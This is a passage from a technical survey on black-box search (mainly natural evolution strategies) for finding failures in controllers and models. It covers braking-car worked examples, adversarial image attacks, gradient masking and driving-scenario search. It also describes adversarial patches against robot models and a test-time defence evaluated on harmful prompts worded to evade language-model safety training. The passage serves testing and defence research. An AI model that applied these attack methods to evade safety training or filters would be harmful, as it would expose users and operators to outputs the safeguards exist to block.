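Projecting tests onto a finite set makes the score jump, even where the original score was smooth. Suppose the simulator could run the braking car only at 18, 20 and 22 m/s. In clear air, the score would then take only the values 15.75, 10 and 3.75 m. At 20 m/s with σ = 0.05, almost every perturbed test would round to 20 m/s, so the estimated slope with respect to speed would be zero. With σ = 0.2, enough tests would reach the neighbouring speeds to give a slope of −11.0, close to the original −12. The smoothing scale therefore has to be comparable to the gaps between valid tests.

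The tester should also project only the tests that the simulator runs, not the centre x. Rounding x after each step would undo every step shorter than half a gap. AdvSim avoids this by projecting the path but not the underlying perturbation.

### How far to move

| Rule | Update | Length of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | x − αĝ | Proportional to the estimated slope |
| Normalised | x − αĝ/‖ĝ‖ | Always α |
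| Sign | x − α·sign(ĝ) | α in every parameter, α√d in total |
| Adaptive, such as Adam | Divides each component by its recent typical size | Similar in every parameter |

The plain rule takes long steps where the score changes steeply and short ones where it is nearly flat, which is often the opposite of what a tester wants. The step length also depends on the score's units. Switching from metres to centimetres makes every step 100 times longer. *On the Application of Danskin's Theorem to Derivative-Free Minimax Optimization* (Al-Dujaili, Srikant and colleagues, 2018) removes this dependence by subtracting the mean from each round's scores and dividing by their standard deviation.

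Normalised steps are a reasonable default with few parameters, but the search takes a full-length step even when the gradient estimate is mostly noise. Sign steps move irrelevant parameters as far as important ones, so if only three parameters out of 100 matter, the other 97 each move by α in a random direction. Adam averages recent estimates before rescaling them, which cancels some of this random movement. If the step length is fixed, the search eventually jumps back and forth across a minimum, and the tester can try halving α before restarting.

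### Two steps with the braking car

The car starts at 20 m/s in fog of 0.4, which is x = (u, f) = (0.5, 0.4) in the rescaled units. The search uses σ = 0.2 and normalised steps of length 0.25. To separate the path from sampling error, this example uses the exact gradient of the smoothed score and applies the braking formula above 22 m/s too:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u} = -11 - 2u - 1.6\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{f-0.6}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial f} = -\frac{7.2 + 1.6u}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{f-0.6}{\sigma}\right)$$

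The factor 7.2 + 1.6u is the margin in metres that the car loses in thick fog, which is 8 m at the start.

| | Speed | Fog | Score s | Slope of J in speed | Slope of J in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 m/s | 0.4 | 10 m | −12.3 | −9.7 |
| After one step | 20.8 m/s | 0.55 | 7.6 m | −13.0 | −16.2 |
| After two steps | 21.4 m/s | 0.75 | −2.9 m | | |

The gradient at the start has length 15.6, so the first step adds 0.25 × 12.3/15.6 = 0.20 to u and 0.25 × 9.7/15.6 = 0.15 to f. The new point is closer to the fog threshold, so more perturbed tests land beyond it and the fog slope steepens. The second step then turns towards fog and crosses the threshold. The car now needs 47.9 m to stop.

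As before, a search using exact derivatives of the unsmoothed score would raise only the speed and end at 22 m/s with 3.75 m to spare.

If the first gradient were estimated from ten random pairs instead of computed exactly, each component would have a standard error of about 6, and the direction would typically be off by about 19 degrees. About two times in three, the first step would end somewhere between 20.5 m/s in fog of 0.61 and 20.9 m/s in fog of 0.48. A second step using the exact gradient would still reach a failing test from either point. But in roughly one estimate in 25, the fog component would have the wrong sign, and the first step would move into thinner fog.

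A single pair per step would make the path much more erratic. About 68% of the time, neither test would reach thick fog, so the whole score difference would come from speed. The search would then raise the speed but be equally likely to raise or lower the fog level.

Sampling also helps, because the perturbed tests can fail before the centre does. At the start, 3.7% of the perturbed tests fail, so a round of ten pairs has a 54% chance of finding a failure before the search moves. After one exact step, 25% fail, and the next round has a 99.9% chance of finding a failure.

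### A score that guides the search

The estimator uses only differences between scores, so the score should change whenever a test gets closer to failure. A binary failure flag changes only when a test actually fails. From the same start, 46% of ten-pair estimates with a flag would be exactly zero because none of the 20 tests would fail, and every other estimate would already include a failing test. A gradient estimated from a flag therefore can't help find the first failure, whereas a margin in metres gives a useful slope with respect to speed from the first round.

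Taking the minimum over time can hide progress in a similar way. Suppose a car passes a cyclist with 0.8 m of clearance and, half a minute later, a pedestrian with 1.5 m. The score is 0.8 m. A parameter that moves only the pedestrian has no effect on it until that clearance drops below 0.8 m. A soft minimum of the margins m(t) gives the other moments some weight:

$$\tilde s = -\frac{1}{k}\log\sum_t e^{-k\,m(t)}$$

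With k = 2 per metre and only these two moments, the pedestrian has a weight of about 20%, so moving the pedestrian 10 cm closer lowers the score by about 2 cm.

*Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) compares six ways of scoring a temporal-logic rule. It calls a score "shadow-lifting" if partial progress toward satisfying the rule improves the score. The standard score is neither smooth nor shadow-lifting. For NES, the lack of shadow-lifting matters more than the lack of smoothness, because Gaussian perturbations already average over kinks but cannot recover information about progress that the score omits.

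A soft score can be negative even when the rule holds, because the soft minimum over n time steps can be lower than the true one by up to log(n)/k, or 3.1 m for 500 steps at k = 2. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) proposes a smooth score that is positive only when the rule holds. This is useful for designing a controller, but a tester needs a score that is negative only when the rule is violated. The solution is to guide the search with the soft score and identify failures with the exact one. Both scores can be computed from the same rollout, so this takes no extra queries.

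Many scores add up several terms. AdvSim's objective, for example, combines deviation from the human driver's path with penalties for collisions, lane violations and harsh movements. These terms can conflict. If a merging car makes the controller brake harder, the discomfort penalty rises, but the braking may prevent a collision. The tester can detect such conflicts by estimating a separate gradient for each term from the same rollouts. If the gradients point in opposing directions, separate searches will work better than one search on the sum.

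For rules that join two requirements with "and" or "or", Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini's method tries to violate one requirement at a time instead of using the sum. It learns which requirement is more promising from the recent drop in its score, relative to that score's own scale. Changing a signal's units, for instance from revolutions per minute to revolutions per hour, had almost no effect on the method's performance.

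Penalties can keep the search close to plausible tests. For instance, Corso and colleagues describe a search that penalises other drivers for breaking traffic laws. The λp(x) term introduced earlier, where p(x) is the likelihood of the test, becomes too flat to guide the search when there are many parameters. If ten independent Gaussian parameters are each two standard deviations from their usual values, p is about two billionths of its peak, and its slope is practically zero. Minimising s(x) − λ log p(x) avoids this. The tester knows p and can compute the slope of the penalty exactly, so the penalty adds no noise to the gradient estimate. A test still counts as a failure only if s is negative.

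### From a failing rollout to a usable failure

A search that runs hundreds of noisy rollouts will save some tests that failed by chance. If 200 of the rollouts have a true margin of 1 m and the simulator noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, four or five will score below zero.

Such "flaky" tests are common in driving simulators. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) found that a third of its scenarios in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that in some configurations up to 74% of tests could both pass and fail.

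The tester should therefore replay each failure with fresh random seeds, since the original seed may reproduce the same chance result. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, thirty replays have a 96% chance of reproducing it at least once. The meaning of a low failure rate depends on the source of the randomness. If the randomness represents real sensor noise, the controller does fail that often. If it comes from the timing of the simulator's own processes, the failure may be an artefact. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) addresses artefacts during the search by running each test in two simulators and favouring tests that score low in both, which roughly doubles the amount of simulation.

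Trimming then separates the changes that cause the failure from the others the search made. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes the standard method, delta debugging. It splits the changes between a passing and a failing test into groups, and keeps any smaller set that still causes the failure. If it can't remove any group, it tries smaller groups, and it stops when undoing any single remaining change makes the test pass. If one change out of 100 is responsible, this takes about seven rounds of halving.

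For the braking car, trimming takes two runs. The car stops with 5.6 m of road left when the fog is reset to 0.4, and with 2 m left when the speed is reset to 20 m/s, so the failure needs both changes. Five more runs at 21.4 m/s, halving the fog range each time, would locate the fog threshold to within about 0.01. In scenarios with traffic, the tester can remove other vehicles one at a time and leave each one out if the failure persists. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes this technique.

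Delta debugging assumes that one run settles whether a test fails. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts it to noisy simulators by running each candidate test 30 times. The adapted method groups failures by type, so a shorter test has to reproduce the same type of failure. A faster version accepts cuts after a single run, checks them later with repeated runs, and reverses those that were wrong.

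Trimming was tested on an elevator dispatcher, a small rover steered by a neural network, and a robot arm whose controller turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It can make a failure more repeatable as well as easier to understand. In every elevator scenario, the shortened tests reproduced their failures more often than the originals did, because the cuts also removed events that added randomness.

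NES samples many tests close together, so one round may save ten versions of the same crash. After trimming, the tester can group failures that have the same type and need the same changes. To quickly check whether two failures belong in the same group, the tester can run the test halfway between them. If that test passes, the two failures may have separate causes.

### Retraining on the failures

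Once the search has found failures, the obvious next step is to train the controller on them. Let θ be the controller's parameters, such as its network weights. The ideal controller has the best possible score in its worst valid test:

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{x} \; s(x, \theta)$$

The inner problem is the search described above, and the outer problem is training. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) uses the same two-level structure for driving, with the policy's reward in place of the safety score.

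Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of the worst-case score with respect to θ, even though changing θ can change which test is worst. Under smoothness conditions, if x* is the only worst test, the gradient is ∇_θ s(x*, θ) with x* held fixed, because a small shift in x* changes the score only to second order. The tester can therefore alternate between searching for a bad test with the controller fixed and improving the controller with the test fixed.

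Al-Dujaili and colleagues do this with evolution strategies on both sides, so neither side needs derivatives. On six benchmark problems with large budgets, the most reliable split was 70% of the evaluations for finding bad tests and 30% for improving the solution. The theorem needs the actual worst test, but a search may return one that is merely bad. If two tests tie for worst, an update that fixes one can worsen the other, and the alternation can keep repeating without progress. Al-Dujaili and colleagues restart from a random solution when the updates reverse direction, but that would discard a controller that took days to train.

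Keeping every failure in the training set is a more practical protection against cycling. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) use such a loop in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*. An evolution strategy trains the controller on a set of scenarios, and a verifier then samples new ones at random. Any scenario that causes a failure joins the set, and training resumes. The loop ends when enough random scenarios pass to bound the failure probability. The method then widens the range of starting conditions and repeats the process. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) extend a set of failures by using a language model to propose variants of one failure, such as the same conflict between two routes in different weather. They use these variants to check whether a software change has fixed the cause.

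Some failures are useless for training because no controller could avoid them. A car at 22 m/s needs 30.25 m for braking alone, so it could not stop before an obstacle 30 m away. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, explain that such tests give the same large penalty whatever the controller does, so the controller learns nothing about avoiding accidents and may become too cautious everywhere. They require that at least one policy can handle each test safely. The failure at 22 m/s with the obstacle at 45 m meets this requirement if a better network could recognise the obstacle in fog within 0.5 s, since the car would then stop with 3.75 m to spare. AdvSim meets it by excluding paths that hit the human driver's recorded route, which also serves as the correct answer in training.

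Failures also go out of date as the controller improves. A new search before every update would keep them current, but at 400 queries per search, a thousand updates would take 400,000 rollouts. *Adv-BMT* (2025) tries two ways to train a driving policy, on a fixed set of dangerous scenarios and against an adversary that adapts to the policy's recent behaviour. Mei and colleagues train a model to predict whether the current policy will pass each stored test, and use its predictions to choose tests that match the policy's current weaknesses without rerunning them all.

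## Perturbing what the model observes

A tester can leave the scene alone and change only what the network receives, such as the pixels of a camera image. The test parameters x are then these changes, one number per pixel value, and a limit on their size keeps the input close to the original. The first adversarial tests to use NES took this form and targeted image classifiers, where each test ends after a single prediction.

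### Image classifiers

The ImageNet classifier that Ilyas and colleagues attacked takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, so d is 268,203 and central finite differences would need 536,406 queries for one gradient. The NES attack used 50 queries per estimate, with σ = 0.001 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and could change each value by at most 0.05. It used a median of 11,550 queries, which is enough for about 230 estimates and is 2% of what finite differences need for a single gradient.

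Each estimate was very rough. With 25 pairs and d = 268,203, its cosine with the true gradient is about 0.01. The attack moves every pixel value by the sign of its estimated derivative. If all the values mattered equally, only about 50.4% of the signs would be correct, but this small excess over half adds up across all the values.

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked the classifier with less information:

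| What the attacker sees | Attacks that succeeded | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the last row, the attack gets only a label from the classifier, which is equivalent to a binary failure flag. It therefore starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original. It also averages the label over small random perturbations to get a graded score. A tester whose simulator reports only pass or fail could do the same from a known failing test, but in this attack the lack of a score increased the median number of queries more than 200-fold.

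*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, 2019) reduced the number of queries by using two regularities in image gradients. The gradient changes little from one step to the next, so the previous estimate is a good first guess (the time prior). Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives, so the attack can perturb whole blocks of pixels together (the data prior). The method treats the search as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm learns from the reward for each choice. It updates a running guess of the gradient after every few queries, and it needed two to four times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks. Describing a throttle signal by a few control points, as in the transmission benchmark, reduces the number of queries for the same reason as the data prior.

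Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, present their attack as a search for a whole distribution of harmful images instead of a single one. The difference from earlier NES attacks is smaller than this suggests, because NATTACK still moves the centre of a Gaussian along the NES gradient. Its gains come from the steps around the estimator, which the researchers added one at a time to the 2018 attack. On one well-defended network, the success rate rose as follows:

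| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| NES attack of 2018 | 42.3% |
| Clip only the images that the network sees, not the centre of the search | 54.7% |
| Also search in coordinates that always map to valid pixel values | 83.3% |
| Also standardise the scores in each round | 90.9% |

The first change is equivalent to projecting the tests that the simulator runs, but not x itself. NATTACK also searches much more widely than the original attack. Its σ of 0.1 in the new coordinates corresponds to a change of about 0.05 in the value of a mid-grey pixel, which is more than the 0.031 that most of the experiments allowed. This wider search requires a budget of up to 180,000 queries per image, from 600 rounds of 300.

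### How NES compares with later attacks

*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) compares NES, using its 2018 settings, with consensus-based optimisation (CBO), which keeps a population of candidate inputs. At each step, CBO computes an average of the candidates that gives the most damaging ones much more weight. It then pulls every candidate towards this average and adds noise proportional to the candidate's distance from it.

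The table gives the median number of queries among successful attacks, with the failure rate in brackets. On ImageNet, the target is the classifier that Ilyas and colleagues attacked, and NES and CBO perturb blocks of pixels.

| Task | NES | CBO | Another strong method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images), chosen wrong label | 1,786 (0%) | 310 (0%) | Diagonal CMA-ES: 645 (0%) |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 1,072 (1.6%) | 120 (1.5%) | Square Attack: 24 (0.3%) |
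| ImageNet, chosen wrong label | 7,651 (1.7%) | 7,800 (3.5%) | CMA-ES: 4,692 (0%) |

The ImageNet results in the last column come from earlier papers, so small differences may come from differences in set-up. The large differences show that NES is no longer an efficient way to attack a classifier. CBO needs about a sixth or a ninth of the queries NES needs on the two easier tasks, though it loses this advantage on the hardest one.

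Consensus hopping, a variant of CBO, redraws all the candidates around the average with a fixed σ, which makes it almost the same algorithm as NES. Its median on CIFAR-10 is 1,837 queries, which suggests that CBO's advantage comes from keeping the candidates spread out, with noise that shrinks as they converge, and not from the weighting. CBO also moves more often because it uses only 10 queries per step, compared with about 50 for NES.

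Square Attack adds random squares of colour to the image and keeps those that make the classifier's answer worse, without estimating a gradient. This works because convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers, are especially sensitive to square patches. When Roith and colleagues used NES to move and resize a fixed set of 50 squares, it failed on 29.6% of images, so knowing which changes matter helps only if the search method can use them.

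NES also did badly when it could change only one pixel and had to choose the pixel's position and colour, fooling the classifier on 2.5% of images, compared with 7.5% for CBO. The smoothing scale is probably part of the reason. The position runs from 0 to 1 across 224 pixels, so σ = 0.001 is less than a quarter of a pixel's width, and NES can compare a pixel only with its immediate neighbours.

### When the network's own gradient misleads

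A tester with full access to a network can differentiate it, but this is not always a stronger test than estimating a gradient from queries. Some networks have derivatives that are zero, random or misleading, so an attack that follows them fails even though harmful inputs lie close by. This is called gradient masking, and it can make a fragile network look robust.

Suppose a classifier's margin for the correct label falls by 4 per unit of image brightness, and its designer adds a step that rounds brightness to the nearest 0.1. The derivative is now zero wherever it exists, so a gradient attack cannot start. The network is hardly safer, because the margin still drops by 0.4 at every rounding threshold. With σ = 0.05, the smoothed margin has a slope within 1.5% of −4, so NES finds the weakness. With σ = 0.01, NES has the same problem as the gradient attack if it starts midway between two thresholds,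 because the slope there is almost zero.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues attacked several published defences with SPSA, which uses only the network's outputs, and reduced their accuracy to near zero. The defences had looked strong because earlier evaluations used attacks that fail when gradients are masked.

Li and colleagues tested 13 defences with several kinds of attack. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against five of the defences. The gradient attack, BPDA, has full access to the network and uses smooth approximations in place of the parts that have no useful derivative.

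| Defence | Gradient attack | Finite differences, pixel by pixel | NES attack of 2018 | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked images (adversarial training) | 46.9% | 16.9% | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| Training against a second, attacking network | 48.9% | 76.4% | 53.7% | 98.3% |
| Coding each pixel by the thresholds it exceeds | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | 100% | 5.9% | 96.2% | 100% |
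| Randomly moving pixels, then removing noise | 97.0% | not tested | 8.5% | 100% |

The second row shows the clearest sign of masking. All three attacks without derivatives beat the gradient attack there, even though it has more information and should do at least as well. For adversarial training, the results of the gradient attack and NATTACK differ by at most a percentage point, which suggests that this network's resistance is mostly real.

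The third and fourth rows show why it helps to perturb all the pixels at once. A small change to one pixel rarely crosses a coding threshold, so its finite difference is usually zero. If parts of the network switch off at random, the resulting noise is much larger than the effect of one pixel. NES changes all the pixels together, so some of them cross thresholds and their combined effect is easier to distinguish from the noise.

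However, an attack that doesn't need derivatives can still miss failures. In the last row, the 2018 NES attack succeeded on only 8.5% of images while NATTACK succeeded on all of them, so a tester who had run only the NES attack would have called this defence robust.

The gap can also be small. Roith and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained digit classifier that kept 89.62% accuracy under a standard gradient attack. CBO lowered this to 88.53% with a million queries.

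### From one wrong prediction to a failed rollout

A misread image matters for a controller only if the actions that follow lead to a failure later, whereas for a classifier the misreading is itself a failure. At 20 m/s in clear air, the braking car stops with 10 m to spare. Suppose its camera takes 20 images per second, and perturbed images hide the obstacle from its network. Each missed image delays braking by 0.05 s and uses up 1 m of the margin, so the car crashes only if it misses more than ten in a row from the moment it should begin to brake. Perturbing the same number of images before the obstacle comes into view would not delay braking.

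If a tester searches for the perturbations of all images together and scores the whole rollout, a five-second test with 84 × 84 pixel images has 705,600 parameters, and every query requires a full simulation. The studies below avoid most of this computation in different ways, and none of them uses Gaussian NES.

In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019) use finite differences to attack one image at a time. They tested controllers for a driving simulator, two Atari games and two simulated walking robots. Each query is a pass through the controller's network, not a rollout, so it is relatively quick, but an image still takes 14,112 queries, two for each of its 7,056 pixels.

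To reduce this number, they measure the derivative at randomly chosen pixels, then at the neighbours of those where it is large. This took about 1,200 to 6,000 queries per image in the driving simulator and harmed the controller about as much as using the full gradient. It works because pixels with large derivatives cluster in the image, which is also the idea behind the data prior.

Even 1,200 queries per image take too long for an attack on a moving car. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compute one perturbation from the first images of an episode and add it to all later ones. The controller's network estimates the future reward of each possible action. A perturbation computed from the 20% of images where these estimates differed most did more damage than one from the 20% where they differed least, because a wrong action does little harm when the estimates are nearly equal. Random noise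 of the same size had little effect. In the braking example, the most useful images would be those from around the time the car has to brake.

### Controllers trained to be safe

An attack can make a controller break safety rules without lowering its reward, so reward is a poor guide to safety. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers trained to earn reward within a limit on safety violations. The attack uses gradient ascent with only the sign of each gradient component, as in the attack by Ilyas and colleagues. However, the attacker computes a first-order gradient by differentiating through its own learned models, and never queries the controller to find a perturbation.

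These models learn from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and from the attacker's own practice in a similar environment. One imitates a controller, another predicts the next observation, and a third scores how much that observation differs from the safe recordings. Together they estimate how a perturbation will affect safety one step later.

The researchers tested the attack on five tasks, four with simulated cars and drones and one on a driving map, each with three limits on the size of the perturbation. The attack caused more safety violations than every other attack with the same access in 12 of the 15 combinations. In seven of those, it also beat attacks that could use the controller's own estimates of reward and safety cost. But the researchers did not compare the attack with NES on the real controller, so the results don't show whether learned models would be the better choice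 for a tester who has query access.

Fan and colleagues also point out that an attack can lower the total violations in an episode while making the outcome worse, because a car that crashes early has less time for further violations. They therefore report the violation rate per step and how often episodes ended early. A search that used the total as its score could steer away from the worst crashes.

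### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models, Pi0 and RDT, by placing a patterned sphere with a radius of 3 cm in view of the robot's cameras. The sphere changes the scene but affects the robot only through its images. SPSA, a close relative of NES, adjusts the pattern's 128 × 128 colour pixels (49,152 numbers) using perturbations of +1 or −1, with two perturbed evaluations per update.

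Over 13 simulated tasks, the sphere lowered average success by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, depending on the model and how cluttered the scene was. On a real two-armed robot, printed spheres lowered success on five tasks by 25.6 points for RDT and 31.8 for Pi0. The pattern transferred well, probably in part because the search had randomly rotated, scaled and recoloured it, which favours patterns that work under many conditions.

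The comparison is with an empty scene, so some of the drop may come from having any strange object in view. This part seems small. A pattern optimised only to make the arm's movements jerky lowered success by 8 to 12 points, so the sphere's presence alone probably accounts for no more than that.

The experiments also support using a graded score. When Yang and colleagues optimised the pattern only for task failure, a yes-or-no outcome, success fell by 15 to 19 points. Adding terms for how far the arm strayed from its usual path and how jerkily it moved roughly doubled the drop.

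### Lowering a harm score instead of raising it

The same estimator can also repair a model's behaviour. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses the forward-difference version to make a language model's replies less harmful. The method perturbs the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the model. The model replies to each perturbed prompt, and OpenAI's moderation service scores the reply in 13 categories of harm. The method minimises the score of the worst category.

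The main test used 2,000 harmful requests worded to get past safety training. For Llama 3.1-8B, the number of prompts with flagged replies fell from 218 to 0, usually after one step, while the best of three other defences left 85. For the smaller Gemma 3-1B, the number fell from 278 to 59. On 210 harmless prompts with similarly unusual wording, average harm scores did not rise for any of the five models tested.

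Eight perturbations per step were enough, even though a 100-word prompt has hundreds of thousands of embedding values. Llama's results hardly changed when σ ranged from 0.005 to 0.15 or when the number of perturbations ranged from 1 to 32. Gemma's results were more sensitive to both.

These results probably overstate how harmless the replies are, because the same moderation service guides the search and counts the failures. The search stops once the score falls below 0.1, so it may end with a harmful reply that the service misses. A separate judge would help test this.

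It is also unclear how much the gradient contributes. Llama improved even with one perturbation per step, so almost any small change to the prompt may be enough if the system keeps trying until the score is low. RESTA, a rival defence, adds random noise to the embeddings and still left 199 flagged cases, but it chooses its reply by majority vote instead of by the harm score. A fairer comparison would draw random perturbations until one reply scored below 0.1, with the same number of queries.

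Saglam and Kalogerias also reversed the search to raise the harm score, but it didn't produce meaningfully harmful replies. They take this as a sign that safety training protects the whole neighbourhood of a prompt. Their other explanation, less reassuring for a tester, is that most replies already score close to zero, so the differences between perturbed prompts are mostly noise and the gradient estimate has no useful direction. The same model does fail on the 218 flagged prompts, which small perturbations of a safe prompt do not reach.

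## Searching for dangerous driving scenarios: NES against other methods

Most tests of self-driving software change the traffic around the car rather than its camera images. AdvSim (Wang et al., 2021) compared NES with four other methods of searching for dangerous traffic scenarios, and NES came third.

### Moving one vehicle

AdvSim perturbs the acceleration and steering of a vehicle near the self-driving car, as well as that vehicle's starting position, heading and speed. If acceleration and steering each changed twice a second for five seconds, x would have 24 numbers.

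The tested software takes its input from LiDAR, a laser scanner that records surrounding surfaces as a cloud of points. When the search moves a vehicle, AdvSim must therefore also edit the recording. It deletes the vehicle's original points and fills the gap with simulated background. It then adds simulated points for the vehicle in its new position and deletes the real points the vehicle would now hide. This lets the search find failures of perception as well as planning. In one scene, the search changed the path of a bus, and the self-driving car hit a pedestrian crossing the road.

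Wang and colleagues tested four learned planners on 409 scenes recorded in North American cities. The table shows how often each planner collided within five seconds, before and after a search with Bayesian optimisation.

| Planner | How it plans | Recorded traffic | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL | Predicts the car's path directly from LiDAR and a map | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP | Predicts a cost for every location and picks a cheap path | 14.5% | 42.2% |
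| PLT | Detects and predicts other vehicles, then weighs safety costs | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | Predicts which areas will be occupied and plans around them | 8.5% | 32.0% |

These rates come from an open-loop test. The planner receives one second of LiDAR data and returns a five-second plan, which the simulator follows to the end. A real car would replan many times in those five seconds. For P3, only 3.9% of the scenes after the search led to a collision within three seconds, so most of the 32.0% that collided did so in the last two seconds, when replanning would have had the most time to help. Even in the recorded traffic, P3's plan led to a collision in 8.5% of scenes. The rates are useful for comparing search methods but are weak evidence of how often the car would crash.

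### Five search methods on one planner

Wang and colleagues then ran five search methods against P3. The computing time is per scene.

| Search method | Scenes with a collision | Queries | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 8.5% | – | – |
| Bandit-TD | 14.6% | 100 | 5 minutes |
| Random search | 14.7% | 100 | 5 minutes |
| NES | 19.1% | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Genetic algorithm | 23.3% | 1,600 | 80 minutes |
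| Bayesian optimisation | 28.5% | 75 | 4 minutes |

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, to all the tests so far. For any untried test, the model predicts a score and how uncertain that prediction is. The method next runs a test with a dangerous predicted score, high uncertainty or both. AdvSim used the first 20 tests to build the initial model, and the method then chose the other 55 one at a time.

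The genetic algorithm kept 32 candidate movements and replaced them over 50 generations, drawing mostly on the candidates that scored as most dangerous. "Random search" here changes one parameter at a time and undoes the change unless the test becomes more dangerous, so it is closer to hill climbing than to independent random testing. Bandit-TD is the 2019 bandit attack described earlier, which starts each gradient estimate from the previous one.

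NES used 10 samples per step for 20 steps, with a learning rate of 0.25 and a probe size of 0.5, on parameters scaled to between −1 and 1. That would make 200 queries, so the reported 400 implies that each sample was an antithetic pair. With 24 parameters and a linear score, ten pairs would give a gradient estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.53. That is good enough to make progress, although 20 steps leave little time to correct a bad one.

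The query counts differ too much for a fair ranking. NES beat Bandit-TD and random search but used four times as many queries as either, and it lost to a genetic algorithm that used four times as many as NES. Its gaps to these three methods are all under five percentage points, which could plausibly be chance with 409 scenes. Bayesian optimisation's lead is much more convincing, because it found more collisions than NES with fewer than a fifth of the queries. That lead may be larger than the table shows, because elsewhere the paper reports a collision rate of 32.0% for what seems to be the same search, with the other measurements matching to the last digit.

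Wang and colleagues attribute the ranking to the small number of parameters and to a score that is not smooth, which they expect to make gradients harder to estimate. The first reason is more convincing. With few parameters, 75 tests can cover enough of the space to build a useful model, and Bayesian optimisation uses the results of all of them, while NES discards its 20 queries after every step. Jumps in the score do make gradient estimates noisier, but they should also hurt Bayesian optimisation, because a standard Gaussian process assumes a fairly smooth function.

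The results with several vehicles also fit this reading. When the search could move two vehicles, the collision rate rose slightly, from 32.0% to 33.5%. It then fell with each further vehicle, to 26.9% with five, although more vehicles should give the search more ways to cause a crash. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger space was harder to search and that they had sampled too few paths for each vehicle. They did not run NES with several vehicles, where it might have caught up.

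NES might also have done better with another probe size. AdvSim projects every path onto a finite set, so a small probe often leaves the projected path unchanged. Wang and colleagues report only one probe size, 0.5, and no comparison with others. It is also unclear whether 0.5 is the standard deviation of each parameter or the length of the whole perturbation. With 24 parameters, each parameter moves about five times as far under the first reading as under the second.

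NES can run its 20 queries per step at the same time, an advantage that query counts don't show. With 20 machines, it needs 20 rounds, or about a minute at three seconds per query. Bayesian optimisation in its usual form needs 56 rounds, one for the initial tests and 55 for the rest, which takes nearly three minutes. Variants that choose several tests at once narrow this gap.

### The choice of score mattered more

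Using Bayesian optimisation against P3, Wang and colleagues also compared several scores:

| What the search tries to increase | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|
| Discomfort and broken traffic rules | 9.0% |
| Closeness to another vehicle | 13.5% |
| Distance from the human driver's path | 14.8% |
| P3's own training loss | 18.3% |
| Collision cost, summed over time | 30.6% |
| Collision cost and distance from the human path | 32.0% |
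| Collision cost, distance, discomfort and broken rules | 29.5% |

Switching from closeness to the best combination raised the collision rate by 18.5 points, while the best and worst search methods differed by only about 14. Closeness is the usual miss distance with its sign reversed, so this result applies to a very common choice of score. It probably did poorly because it depends on a single instant, unlike a summed cost. A tester with a weak search should therefore try another score before replacing the optimiser.

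Wang and colleagues also retrained P3 on scenes that the search had made dangerous. Its collision rate fell from 32.0% to 17.7% on such scenes and from 8.5% to 7.3% on recorded traffic. Retraining on difficult recorded scenes, without any search, lowered the two rates to 21.1% and 7.0%, so the search accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The 17.7% may also be an underestimate, since a new search aimed at the retrained planner would probably find other failures. The dangerous scenes seem quite specific to the planner they were made for. The original P3 collided in only 14.0% of those made for the NMP planner and 6.8% of those made for IL.

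### Derivatives through the vehicles' motion

NES assumes that the simulator supplies no derivatives. In driving, however, the other vehicles move according to simple equations that are easy to differentiate, even if the camera renderer and the controller are black boxes. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) computes gradients through these equations only.

Let a be an earlier acceleration of another vehicle, p the vehicle's later position, and q the later position of the tested car. If the score s is the distance between them, then

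$$\frac{ds}{da} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial p}\frac{dp}{da} + \frac{\partial s}{\partial q}\frac{dq}{da}$$

The first term describes how the acceleration moves the other vehicle. The second describes how the tested car reacts to what it observes, and computing it requires derivatives of the renderer and the controller. KING drops the second term. It reruns the whole simulation after each update, so the controller's reaction still affects the next score, but not the current gradient.

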